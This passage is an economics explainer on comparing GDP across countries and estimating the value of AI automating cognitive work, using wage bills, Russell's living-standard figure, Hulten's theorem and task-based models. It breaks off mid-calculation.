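Some products, such as housing and government services, are very hard to compare between countries. Deaton and Heston (2010) call them "comparison resistant" in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts*. To compare state schools, for example, statisticians have to start from costs such as teachers' pay. If teachers in B earn half as much as teachers in A, a PPP that uses their pay treats an hour of teaching as equally valuable in both countries. That could be badly wrong if teachers in A have better training and equipment.

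Economists who need data over long periods often use the Penn World Table, a database that Heston helped create at the University of Pennsylvania. It combines ICP prices with national accounts to give PPP-adjusted output for many countries over several decades. New price data and revised national accounts can change its figures even for distant years, so studies that use different versions may reach different results. Deaton and Heston warn that some international comparisons are "close to impossible, even in theory".

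### World output on both bases

Gross world product is the GDP of all countries added together after conversion to one currency. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) twice-yearly forecast, the *World Economic Outlook*, gives the total both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity (PPP). The 2024 shares come from its October 2024 edition, and the 2025 PPP shares come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The 2026 market-rate shares use the October 2026 forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

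| | At market exchange rates | At PPP |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2025 | $118 trillion | $210 trillion |
| World output, 2026 (April forecast) | $126 trillion | $223 trillion |
| US share, 2024 | 26.5% | 15.0% |
| Chinese share, 2024 | 16.6% | 19.1% |
| US share, latest | about 25.5% (2026) | 14.6% (2025) |
| Chinese share, latest | about 16.8% (2026) | 19.6% (2025) |

China's economy is therefore about two-thirds the size of the American one at market rates and about a third larger at PPP. The PPP total for the world is higher because it values output at roughly American prices, and prices are lower in most other countries. A claim that AI will raise world output by 10 per cent could mean $12 trillion a year at market rates or $21 trillion at PPP, so the dollar figure is of little use without knowing which conversion was used.

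Changes in these totals from year to year are also a poor guide to growth. At market rates, the IMF's total rises by 6.9 per cent between 2025 and 2026, but its forecast for real growth on the same basis is only 2.6 per cent. Inflation and currency movements account for the difference. If the peso in the example fell from 10 to 12.5 to the dollar and peso prices stayed the same, B's GDP would fall from $4,000 to $3,200 even though B provided as many haircuts as before. By October the IMF had raised its market-rate total for 2026 to just over $128 trillion.

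### How far a country's level can move

Estimates of the size of an economy can be much less reliable than estimates of its growth rate. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians moved the base year of their accounts from 1990 to 2010, and estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89 per cent. On paper, Nigeria overtook South Africa as Africa's largest economy. When statisticians rebase accounts in this way, they update the prices and also survey the economy again, finding industries that were tiny or absent at the last survey, such as mobile telephony in Nigeria.

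Nigeria has since rebased its GDP again, with 2019 as the base year. This raised nominal GDP for that year by 40.8 per cent, according to the IMF, partly because the new accounts cover more of the digital economy and of informal work such as small-scale farming. The IMF put Nigeria's share of world output at PPP at 0.8 per cent for 2024 in its October 2024 figures and at 1.1 per cent for 2025 in its April 2026 figures. Rebasing explains most of that rise, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest an economic boom.

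Other countries' accounts are also out of date. The IMF's April 2026 notes list 2019 as the last year for which the Central African Republic has actual national accounts, and 2001 as the base year for Algeria and Gabon. They list Canada and France as using chain-weighting since 1980, but not China, whose base year is 2015. Products that have become much cheaper since 2015 therefore tend to count for more in Chinese growth than they would under chain-weighting.

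New PPPs can change comparisons between countries as much as new national accounts can. Before December 2007, the usual estimates put China's 2005 GDP at close to $9 trillion at PPP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Large is China's Economy?* China then took part in the ICP for the first time, and the new prices cut the figure by about 40 per cent. Elekdag and Lall report that the old estimate had relied on a comparison of Chinese and American prices from 1986.

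That round lowered China's estimated share of world output in 2007 from 15.8 to 10.9 per cent and India's from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent. The estimate of world growth in 2007 fell from 5.2 to 4.7 per cent, mainly because these two fast-growing economies had less weight. The data also raised the estimated average gap in GDP per person between two randomly chosen countries by about 5 per cent, according to *Reshaping the World* (Deaton 2014).

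The most recent round changed much less. The IMF calculated that the 2021 prices lowered the US share of world output in 2024 from 15.6 to 15.0 per cent and raised China's from 18.9 to 19.1 per cent. Russia's share rose from 2.9 to 3.6 per cent, which makes its economy about a quarter larger relative to the world. World growth was unchanged to one decimal place. PPPs are probably more reliable now that China takes part and the rounds are closer together, but a single country's figure can still change substantially.

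Between rounds of price surveys, the IMF updates each PPP by the difference in inflation between the country and the United States. If B's GDP deflator rises by 20 per cent and A's by 10 per cent, a PPP of 7.45 pesos becomes 7.45 × 1.20 ÷ 1.10, or about 8.13. Any difference in how the two countries adjust prices for quality therefore affects the updated PPP. If A's statisticians counted better AI services as a fall in price and B's did not, B would appear to fall behind until the next round, even if both countries used the same services.

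### Ireland in 2015

In March 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office estimated that GDP had grown by 7.8 per cent in 2015 (*Quarterly National Accounts*, 2016). In July it raised the estimate to 26.3 per cent (a release discussed in its *Ireland’s Economic Growth Figures*, 2016). This revision of 18.5 percentage points is far larger than the usual revisions to American annual growth.

Real GDP rose from €193 billion to €244 billion, but employment grew by only 2.6 per cent and household consumption by 4.5 per cent. The extra output came to about €1 million for each additional job. GDP per worker, a rough measure of labour productivity, rose by 23 per cent in a single year. If the same thing happened today, some people would surely attribute it to AI.

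This happened because multinational companies moved intangible assets they already owned, such as patents, to Ireland. Khder and colleagues found no matching increase in employment or in new physical capital. An official answer to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2016) listed the main ways multinationals affect Irish GDP. Moving patents to Ireland reduces the royalties that firms there pay abroad. Companies with headquarters in Ireland also hire foreign factories to make goods that appear in Ireland's trade figures. Aircraft leasing earns large fees and employs few people.

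An AI company could do the same with a model. Suppose a US company trains a model and its Irish subsidiary sells access to European customers for 100. The subsidiary spends 20 on data-centre services and sends 60 to its parent in royalties, so its value added is 20. The parent then transfers ownership of the model to the subsidiary, and the royalties stop. Irish value added rises to 80 and American value added falls by 60, even though the engineers who built the model have not moved and the same servers still run it.

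Ireland's statisticians had followed the international rules, which assign an asset and its income to the economic owner, roughly the party that bears the risks and takes the rewards of using it. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) points out that GDP would have risen just as much if an independent firm in Ireland had bought the assets and used them in production. This is a fair defence of the rules for an ordinary sale, but a company can in principle locate a patent anywhere without employing people there, as a factory must. Khder and colleagues conclude that the standards need a clearer concept of economic ownership so that countries record multinationals' transactions consistently.

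The distortion matters much less for world output, because Ireland's gain should appear as another country's loss if both record the transfer. For a single country, it can outweigh all other changes in GDP. GNP should exclude profits that belong to foreign owners, but the Central Statistics Office warned that GNP could also mislead and advised people to look at consumption, employment and retail sales. The same caution applies to companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips in one country and has them made in another.

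### Which conversion to use

PPP is better for comparing living standards, because people buy most of their haircuts, housing and schooling at local prices. An estimate that values artificial general intelligence by what it would take to give everyone a rich country's living standard should therefore use PPP. Even at PPP, GDP per person is a poor measure of living standards, since it includes investment, as well as profits that go abroad. The ICP also publishes actual individual consumption, which covers what households buy and the services, such as health care, that governments provide to them individually. In some of the richest countries, actual individual consumption per person is a third of GDP per person or less, according to the World Bank's *New International Comparison Program data sheds light on global economy*.

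Market rates are better for comparing what countries can buy at world prices, such as advanced chips. B's GDP would buy eight phones abroad at $500 each, although its PPP figure of $5,370 implies almost eleven. Likewise, China's larger GDP at PPP does not mean that it can buy more imported chips than the United States.

Many AI projects need both kinds of input. Suppose a data centre in A costs $1,000, with $600 going to chips and $400 to local building work. In B the chips cost 6,000 pesos. If building work, like haircuts, costs 5 pesos in B for every dollar it costs in A, it comes to 2,000 pesos. The project then costs 8,000 pesos, or $800 at the market rate. The right conversion for this budget is 8 pesos to the dollar, which is neither the market rate nor the general PPP.

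PPP weights are suited to measuring how fast the world's production of goods and services is growing. The IMF uses them for its headline figure, and they are the only practical choice for comparisons that reach back before modern currency markets. Market weights are better for judging how fast the dollar market for a global AI company might grow. In April 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 per cent for the year with PPP weights and 2.6 per cent with market weights, according to JM Financial Services, an Indian broker. The PPP figure is higher because it gives more weight to emerging economies, many of which are growing quickly.

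The choice of weights also changes how much an AI boom in one country would raise measured world growth. With the 2024 shares, an extra percentage point of growth in the United States adds 0.27 points to world growth at market weights but only 0.15 at PPP weights. An extra point in China adds 0.17 at market weights and 0.19 at PPP weights.

A forecast should use the same conversion for its starting level and its growth rate. If world output of $128 trillion at market rates grows by 2.6 per cent a year, it reaches about $214 trillion at constant prices after 20 years. Applying the PPP growth rate of 3.1 per cent to the same starting figure gives $236 trillion. The extra $22 trillion comes entirely from mixing the two methods.

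## Pricing cognitive work from wages and living standards

There are two quick ways to estimate the monetary value of automating cognitive work from output statistics. One starts from what employers now pay for cognitive work, roughly $20–30 trillion a year worldwide. The other starts from what the world would have to produce for everyone to live as well as people in a rich country. The best-known estimate of this second kind is $13,500 trillion, but it is a lump sum covering all future years, so it is not directly comparable with the annual wage figure.

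### From GDP to a wage bill

The first method multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{cognitive wage bill} = \text{GDP} \times \text{labour share} \times \text{cognitive share of pay}$$

The United States accounts for about 25.5 per cent of the $128 trillion that the IMF forecasts for world output in 2026, or $32.6 trillion. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the conventional American labour share of 60 per cent, which puts total pay at about $19.6 trillion. If 46 per cent of that pays for cognitive work:

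$$32.6 \times 0.60 \times 0.46 \approx \$9.0 \text{ trillion a year}$$

The 46 per cent comes from Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, who were studying the pandemic rather than AI. They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and working conditions of nearly 1,000 occupations. They looked for signs that a job could not move home, such as working outdoors every day or hardly ever using email. By their count, people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, and those jobs account for 46 per cent of wages. That means they pay about 45 per cent more than other jobs on average. Dingel and Neiman regard the 37 per cent as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

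Working from home is only a stand-in for cognitive work. A surgeon does a great deal of thinking but cannot operate from the kitchen table. Other researchers therefore draw the boundary elsewhere:

| What counts as cognitive work | Share used | US pay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 occupations in OpenAI's GDPval test | counted directly | $3 trillion (2024 wages) |
| Tasks that people can do remotely (Epoch AI) | 34% of tasks | $6.7 trillion |
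| Jobs that people can do at home (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% of jobs | $7.2 trillion |
| The same jobs, weighted by wages | 46% of wages | $9.0 trillion |
| Management, professional, sales and office jobs (Korinek and colleagues) | 62.4% of employees | $12.2 trillion |

The formula requires a share of wages, and only the 46 per cent figure is one. Using a share of jobs instead assumes that cognitive jobs pay the average wage. They tend to pay more, so the $12.2 trillion estimate is probably too low for the occupations it covers.

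The 34 per cent comes from Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He had a language model, GPT-4o, label every task in O\*NET as remote or not. Only 13 per cent of occupations had their five most important tasks all labelled remote, and 18 per cent had their top three all labelled remote. Most jobs therefore mix remote and non-remote tasks. If AI takes over an estate agent's paperwork but not the viewings, the agent's whole salary overstates the value of the work AI does.

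*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models do real professional tasks. OpenAI chose the test's occupations partly by their total pay. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP, and in each sector took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. The 44 occupations on the final list together earn about $3 trillion a year.

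That figure is low because the list stops at five occupations per sector. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds tasks from 36 more, but those tasks were not chosen to represent GDP, so the results cannot be scaled up to the whole economy. In the 2025 results, experts judged 47.6 per cent of the best model's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. This score does not measure the share of these jobs that the model could do, because the tasks came with complete instructions and left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people. Multiplying the $3 trillion by the score gives $1.4 trillion, but this is not a sound estimate of the value of the work the model could do.

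### The world's wages

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, puts total pay at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives no source, but the figures roughly fit the national accounts. World output was $118 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, so $60 trillion implies a labour share of 51 per cent. If the founders used the World Bank's 2023 total of $105 trillion, quoted in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024), the share is 57 per cent, which is also believable. At purchasing power parity the share would be only 29 per cent, so the $60 trillion is evidently measured at market exchange rates.

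The $60 trillion includes the pay of farm workers, builders and nurses. Mechanize described its goal as the full automation of the economy, but Fortune reported Besiroglu as saying that its immediate focus was white-collar work. If workers receive half of the $128 trillion forecast for 2026, and 46 per cent of their pay comes from cognitive work, the world's cognitive wage bill is about $29 trillion.

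Even this is probably too high. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that those with lower incomes had smaller shares of jobs that can be done from home. Because the classification relies on American job descriptions, it may still overstate the shares in poorer countries. For Latin America and the Caribbean, *The distributional consequences of social distancing on poverty and labour income inequality* found lower shares with its own index than with the American one. Estimates differ widely even for one rich country. *Working from home for good?* lists figures for Germany from 25 to 56 per cent of workers, with the lowest based on what employers considered feasible. If cognitive work made up 30 per cent of pay outside the United States, the world total would be about $22 trillion.

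Karnofsky's test for transformative AI requires AI to be able to do work that earns more than half of the world's wages. Under these boundaries, AI that did all of the world's cognitive work would fall just short of that, but it might pass under Korinek and colleagues' boundary.

### A rich country's living standard for everyone

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) estimated what general-purpose AI would be worth if it raised everyone on Earth to a living standard that people in a developed country would consider respectable. He took this to mean the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain of about $675 trillion. The new total would be about $94,000 for each of 8 billion people.

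To turn a yearly gain into a lump sum, Russell discounted it at 5 per cent. At that rate $100 a year from now is worth about $95 today, because $95 invested at 5 per cent grows to about $100. The value today of a gain that continues for ever is the yearly gain divided by the discount rate:

$$\frac{\$675 \text{ trillion}}{0.05} = \$13{,}500 \text{ trillion}$$

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) repeats this figure. Applying the same method to the world's cognitive wage bill of $29 trillion a year gives $580 trillion. Russell's estimate is about 23 times as large, mainly because he values a much richer world, in which robots build and farm and software does office work.

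The formula assumes that the entire gain starts at once. Russell also calculated the value if the technology arrives gradually, which is $9,400 trillion if the transition takes ten years and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty. The ten-year transition would require growth of about 26 per cent a year, and the twenty-year transition would require 12 per cent. If the ten-year transition began twenty years from now, its value today would be about $3,500 trillion.

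Output would also grow without AI. At 2.6 per cent a year, the IMF's forecast for 2026, it would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion in about 90 years. Counting only the gap between the goal and this path lowers the estimate to about $12,000 trillion. The change is small because, at a 5 per cent discount rate, gains that far in the future add little to the estimate.

The discount rate matters more, since the lump sum is $22,500 trillion at 3 per cent and $6,750 trillion at 10 per cent. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital earns 6.5 per cent a year after depreciation in an economy without AI, and at that rate the lump sum would be about $10,400 trillion. In their model AI raises the return on capital, because firms want more machines than savers can quickly fund. An economy growing by 26 per cent a year would probably have interest rates well above 5 per cent, at least during the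 transition, so Russell's 5 per cent looks low for the world he describes.

His calculation also appears to mix two ways of converting currencies. The starting figure of $76 trillion is close to world output in the mid-2010s at market exchange rates, whereas the goal is a living standard at American prices. A comparison of living standards should use PPP for both. In 2025 world output was 1.78 times as large at PPP as at market rates, and applying that ratio to $76 trillion gives a starting level of about $135 trillion. The gain is then $615 trillion a year and the lump sum $12,300 trillion, only 9 per cent less. But the goal is considerably closer, because output would have to reach about five and a half times its starting level rather than ten times.

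These corrections don't change the order of magnitude much. Whether AI would produce the gain at all is a harder question, which the arithmetic doesn't address. Russell argues that AI could do so without new inventions, by applying existing technology more effectively and more widely. He notes that the last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. He also warns that companies or countries might hoard the technology, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. If homes in good locations cost far more, an income of $94,000 would no longer buy the standard of living it is meant to represent. The $13,500 trillion is the value of reaching the goal, so someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of reaching it should count $1,350 trillion.

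### Why a wage bill differs from extra output

The wage-bill method has a firmer starting point because employers actually pay these sums, but the result is not the amount that AI would add to GDP, as people often assume. Suppose a law firm replaces paralegals whose wage bill is 60 with an AI system that uses 10 worth of chips and electricity, saving 50. The economy still gets the same legal work, plus whatever the paralegals produce elsewhere, minus what other firms could have made with the chips and electricity. Output rises by 50 if the paralegals find work worth 60, rises by 30 if they find work worth 40, and falls by 10 if they find none.

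Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030 shows the same gap for the United States. AI does 12 per cent of the work people used to do, measured by pay. Labour's share of GDP is 60 per cent, so that work used to cost 7.2 per cent of GDP. AI lowers its cost by about 36 per cent, and total factor productivity rises by only about 3 per cent. When AI automates a task outright, the whole wage bill for it moves from workers to the owners of capital, however small the saving. A wage bill is therefore a better guide to how much pay is at risk than to how much output would rise.

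Today's pay also reflects how scarce cognitive workers are. An accountant's salary is roughly what one more accountant is worth now, but a billion more would soon run out of equally valuable work. Suppose AI increases the supply of cognitive work tenfold. US spending on it would fall from $9 trillion to $4.5 trillion if the price fell by 95 per cent, but would double to $18 trillion if the price fell by only 80 per cent.

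Epoch AI gives a precedent for each outcome. Agriculture made up most of output in many pre-industrial societies, but after mechanisation it accounts for only 1–2 per cent of US GDP. British textile production became far more efficient during the Industrial Revolution, yet the industry's share of the economy grew. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs in 2030 is 11.5 per cent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other jobs is 34 per cent higher. Anyone who prices cognitive work from the current wage bill assumes that pay in both kinds of job will stay the same.

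### What an AI company could charge

Investors use wage bills to estimate an AI company's "total addressable market", the most it could sell if every possible customer bought from it. SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, estimated its market at $28.5 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public. About 80 per cent of this was for enterprise applications. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) observes that the global market for IT and software is only $5–6 trillion, and infers that the rest must come from replacing white-collar pay.

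Graylin, a technology executive and investor, argues that competition will prevent AI companies from collecting most of this money. An AI company that replaces a $60,000 employee can charge almost $60,000 only if no rival offers the same service for less. If several do, the price moves towards the cost of running the model, and the saving goes first to the businesses that use AI and later to their customers.

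OpenAI and Anthropic already sell some output from their basic models for 50 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models produce. Baker (2026), in *The AI Economics Don't Add Up*, calculates that a million tokens is enough for about 75 papers of 20 pages each, or less than a cent a paper. If a person earning $40 an hour would need ten hours to write one, the AI company earns less than a cent for work that would have cost $400 in wages. At that price, AI companies would have to sell 150 trillion papers a year to earn the $1 trillion that Baker thinks they need to break even.

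Baker's example relies on most customers being satisfied with the cheapest models, but many are clearly willing to pay more. Graylin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $44 billion in May 2026, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025, although he doubts that such growth will last. Even so, $44 billion is about half a per cent of the American cognitive wage bill. Low prices are less of a problem for an economist because, although they reduce the sellers' revenue, the work still gets done and the customers keep the difference.

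Converting foreign wages at PPP makes the market look larger still. In the earlier example of countries A and B, the market rate was 10 pesos to the dollar and the PPP was 7.45, so an employee in B who earns 100,000 pesos earns $10,000 at the market rate and about $13,400 at PPP. An American company that replaced this employee and managed to charge the full wage would receive 100,000 pesos, which it could exchange for only $10,000. Half of world output in 2026 is about $64 trillion at market rates but about $112 trillion at PPP. The PPP figure is reasonable for comparing how much work people do in different countries, but sellers could not earn that much.

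### Industries that do not exist yet

Most of the errors described so far make a wage bill overstate gains or revenue. In October 2026, the economist Arnold Kling objected that calculations based on existing markets can also be far too low (EconoTimes, *Arnold Kling Questions TAM Calculations for AI's Economic Effects*, 2026). Fewer than 15 per cent of American households had indoor plumbing in 1900, so anyone estimating the market for washing machines then might reasonably have put it at zero. Water pipes and electricity later made possible a range of household products that the 1900 economy did not have.

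Kling's other example is Ford's assembly line, which from December 1913 cut the time to make a car from 12 hours to 90 minutes. If cars had been 1 per cent of GDP in 1913, a calculation based on that share would have valued the 87.5 per cent saving at less than 1 per cent of GDP. By the mid-1920s cars made up a larger share of the economy, partly because they had become much cheaper. A wage bill has the same weakness because it counts only the cognitive work that employers already buy. It gives no value, for example, to a private tutor for every child if hardly any parents can afford one now.

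Kling's objection is a good reason to expect current figures to miss something, but it doesn't show how much. He offers no alternative estimate, and his examples are inventions that succeeded. Some spending on new industries also replaces spending on old ones. For example, families who bought washing machines sent less washing to laundries. The objection is strongest over several decades and much weaker over the next two or three years, when most AI revenue will probably come from work that people already pay for.

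### When the figure is a ceiling and when it is a floor

Despite these faults, a wage bill is useful because anyone can see how it was calculated. A reader who thinks 46 per cent is too high can substitute 34 and get a new answer. The boundaries in the table give American figures between $3 trillion and $12 trillion, and much of that range comes from GDPval's deliberately short list. Even that range is precise enough to show that the stakes are trillions of dollars a year rather than billions.

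Estimates that model production directly differ far more. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. For the United States that would be about $6 trillion a year, much less than the $16 trillion cost of half the inputs. Barnett started from a wage bill of only about $7 trillion, but his estimates for automating remote work range from a doubling of US GDP to a more than tenfold rise, or from $33 trillion to over $290 trillion in extra output a year. The main disagreement is therefore over how the rest of the economy would respond, which a wage bill leaves out. Dingel and Neiman gave a similar warning about their own shares in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, because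 jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't may depend heavily on each other.

By giving today's cognitive work to AI, employers cannot save more in pay than they now spend on wages for that work. This wage bill also limits what AI companies can earn by replacing that pay, and competition would probably keep their revenue far below the limit.

The wage bill is a lower bound on the gain in output only if AI costs almost nothing to run and displaced workers find jobs in which they produce as much as before. The economy would then gain roughly the whole wage bill, plus the value of any additional cognitive work that AI did. Over the next few years, AI will still need expensive chips and many displaced workers will take time to find new jobs, so the wage bill is better treated as an upper bound. Over several decades it could become a lower bound, especially if robots also relieved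 the shortage of physical work.

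## Calculating the GDP effect of automating tasks

To estimate how automating tasks with AI would affect GDP, economists model production as a large set of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or building a wall, and calculate how total output changes when some of them become cheaper. If the savings are small, a single multiplication is enough. If they are large, the result depends on how well the cheaper tasks can replace those that stay expensive. Published estimates range from a total gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to output doubling every year.

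### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication comes from a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten, who later proposed "expanded GDP" with Nakamura. According to Hulten's theorem, a small saving on one task raises total factor productivity (TFP) as follows:

$$\text{gain in TFP} \approx \text{task's share of GDP} \times \text{percentage saving on the task}$$

Suppose contract review costs 5 per cent of GDP and AI cuts that cost by 10 per cent. Firms can now produce the same output and have resources worth 0.5 per cent of GDP left over. If they put those resources back to work, output rises by about 0.5 per cent. When several tasks get cheaper, the total gain is the sum of the gains from each task.

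Firms will also respond to the lower price by reviewing more contracts and doing less of something else. The theorem can ignore this as long as the saving is small. Before AI arrived, firms that wanted to keep costs down had already balanced their spending, so the last dollar spent on contract review added as much to output as the last dollar spent on anything else. Moving a few dollars between tasks therefore adds almost nothing. In symbols, let $C$ be the lowest cost of producing one unit of GDP, $p_i$ the price of task $i$ and $x_i$ the amount of it that firms use. For small price changes:

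$$dC = \sum_i x_i\, dp_i \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dC}{C} = \sum_i \frac{p_i x_i}{C} \times \frac{dp_i}{p_i}$$

Changes in $x_i$ drop out because firms had already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks. The fraction $p_i x_i / C$ is the task's share of GDP, and TFP rises by the same percentage that $C$ falls.

The theorem assumes that prices are close to costs and that the freed workers and machines find equally productive uses.

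### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI in a calculation that first circulated in 2024. It needs four inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out:

- AI could affect tasks that make up 20 per cent of GDP.
- Using AI will be profitable for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years.
- AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs where firms use it.
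- Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the cost of those tasks.

Multiplying the first pair gives the share of tasks that AI changes, 4.6 per cent. Multiplying the second pair gives the average saving on them, 14.4 per cent. The gain is therefore:

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In a US economy of $32.6 trillion, 0.66 per cent is worth about $215 billion a year. But an extra 0.07 percentage points of annual growth would be too small to distinguish from the usual revisions to GDP.

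### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The last column of the table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent and replaces the inputs one after another, from the top down:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
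| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Spread over ten years, 6.8 per cent is 0.68 percentage points a year.

The largest change, from Acemoglu's 20 per cent to Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent, is also the least well supported. The 20 per cent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether a language model could save a significant amount of time. The 60 per cent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel assume that this figure is close to a share of GDP, although Pizzinelli and colleagues did not measure one. Aghion and Bunel also cite another task-based study, which found 18.5 per cent for advanced countries.

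They have a better case for changing the 23 per cent. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that American firms could profitably use AI for 23 per cent of tasks involving computer vision, at the costs of the time. Keeping that figure for a decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. The share would reach about 50 per cent within ten years if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, as computing costs had been doing, and about 80 per cent if they fell by 50 per cent a year.

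To estimate labour savings, Acemoglu took the average of two productivity gains, 14 per cent among customer service staff and 40 per cent among analysts. For customer service staff, Aghion and Bunel instead used the gain of about 25 per cent reached after a few months. They also included a study of programmers that found a 55.8 per cent gain, which Acemoglu had left out because the task studied was very narrow.

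Aghion and Bunel's lowest and highest inputs give estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also made an estimate without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computing boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI matched those increases, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year until firms had finished adopting it. AI's effects may differ in size or speed, but this range has the advantage of coming from economies that had to reorganise around a new technology.

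### Which inputs are out of date

Both estimates use studies of AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Korinek and colleagues collected newer evidence for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. This evidence affects each of the first three inputs differently.

Acemoglu's estimate that AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks now looks too low for a ten-year forecast. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of Anthropic's model Claude for tasks that took up about 14 per cent of working time, averaged across American occupations. That figure excludes other companies' models and gives only half weight to tasks where Claude assists a person.

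The reasoning behind the 23 per cent figure is also out of date, since it concerns computer vision and fixed costs. But adoption is still low. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firms that use AI often use it for only some of their work, so Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI was doing about a tenth of the work it could affect.

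The 27 per cent saving is also out of date. Results from trials and leading firms now suggest productivity gains of roughly 35 to 57 per cent on work done with AI, a range that includes Aghion and Bunel's 40 per cent. Estimates from conversations with Claude imply that people finish tasks about five times as fast, but that is too high for a whole job. As *AI Economics* (2026) points out, a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to meet clients and wait for court dates.

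Korinek and colleagues' version of the formula uses a labour share of 60 per cent and measures the saving in logarithms. With their middle value for mid-2026, 0.35, the gain since 2024 is:

$$0.60 \times 0.14 \times 0.10 \times 0.35 \approx 0.003$$

AI would then have raised American TFP by about 0.3 per cent in roughly two years, almost half of what Acemoglu expected in ten. That is about 0.15 percentage points a year, still less than a quarter of Aghion and Bunel's rate. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, while Aghion and Bunel's requires adoption to speed up considerably. Since the one-tenth figure is partly a guess, the 0.3 per cent is only a rough check.

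### Why large savings break the formula

Hulten's theorem treats each task's share of GDP as fixed, but large cost savings change the shares. The direction and size of the change depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or good can replace another. If the elasticity is zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is below 1, the scarcer task becomes a bottleneck and takes a growing share of spending. Spending moves towards whatever has become cheaper if the elasticity is above 1.

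In the contract review example, the exact gains in output are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Cost of contract review falls by 10% | Cost of contract review falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.52% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 0.56% | 45% |

For the small saving, the theorem's estimate of 0.5 per cent is close whatever the elasticity. For the large saving, it gives 4.5 per cent, but the true gain is ten times that if the elasticity is 2. In that case, firms find so many uses for cheap contract review that its share of spending rises from 5 to 34 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, its share falls to under 2 per cent, and further reductions in its cost would have little effect.

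### What if AI did all remote work?

In his study for Epoch AI, Barnett considered a change far too large for Hulten's theorem. He asked what would happen to US GDP if AI did all remote tasks, 34 per cent of the total by his count. He used a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$:

$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

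$Y$ is output, $R$ is the amount of remote work and $N$ is the amount of other work. If all three start at 1, then $A$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is the initial share of remote work, 0.34.

Imagine 100 workers, 34 of them remote. AI takes over the remote work, and Barnett assumes that half of the displaced workers find other jobs. The non-remote workforce grows from 66 to 83, so $N$ rises to 83 ÷ 66, or 1.26. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the function becomes:

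$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.34}{R} + \dfrac{0.66}{N}}$$

As the number of digital workers grows without limit, the first term in the denominator disappears and output approaches:

$$Y = \frac{N}{0.66} = \frac{1.26}{0.66} \approx 1.9$$

Unlimited remote work would therefore not quite double the economy. Output would reach 1.5 times its starting level if none of the displaced workers found other jobs, and 2.3 times if all of them did.

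At higher elasticities there is no such limit. Barnett considered increases in remote work of 100 to 1,000 times, which might mean tens of billions of digital workers. With half the displaced workers moving, his function gives:

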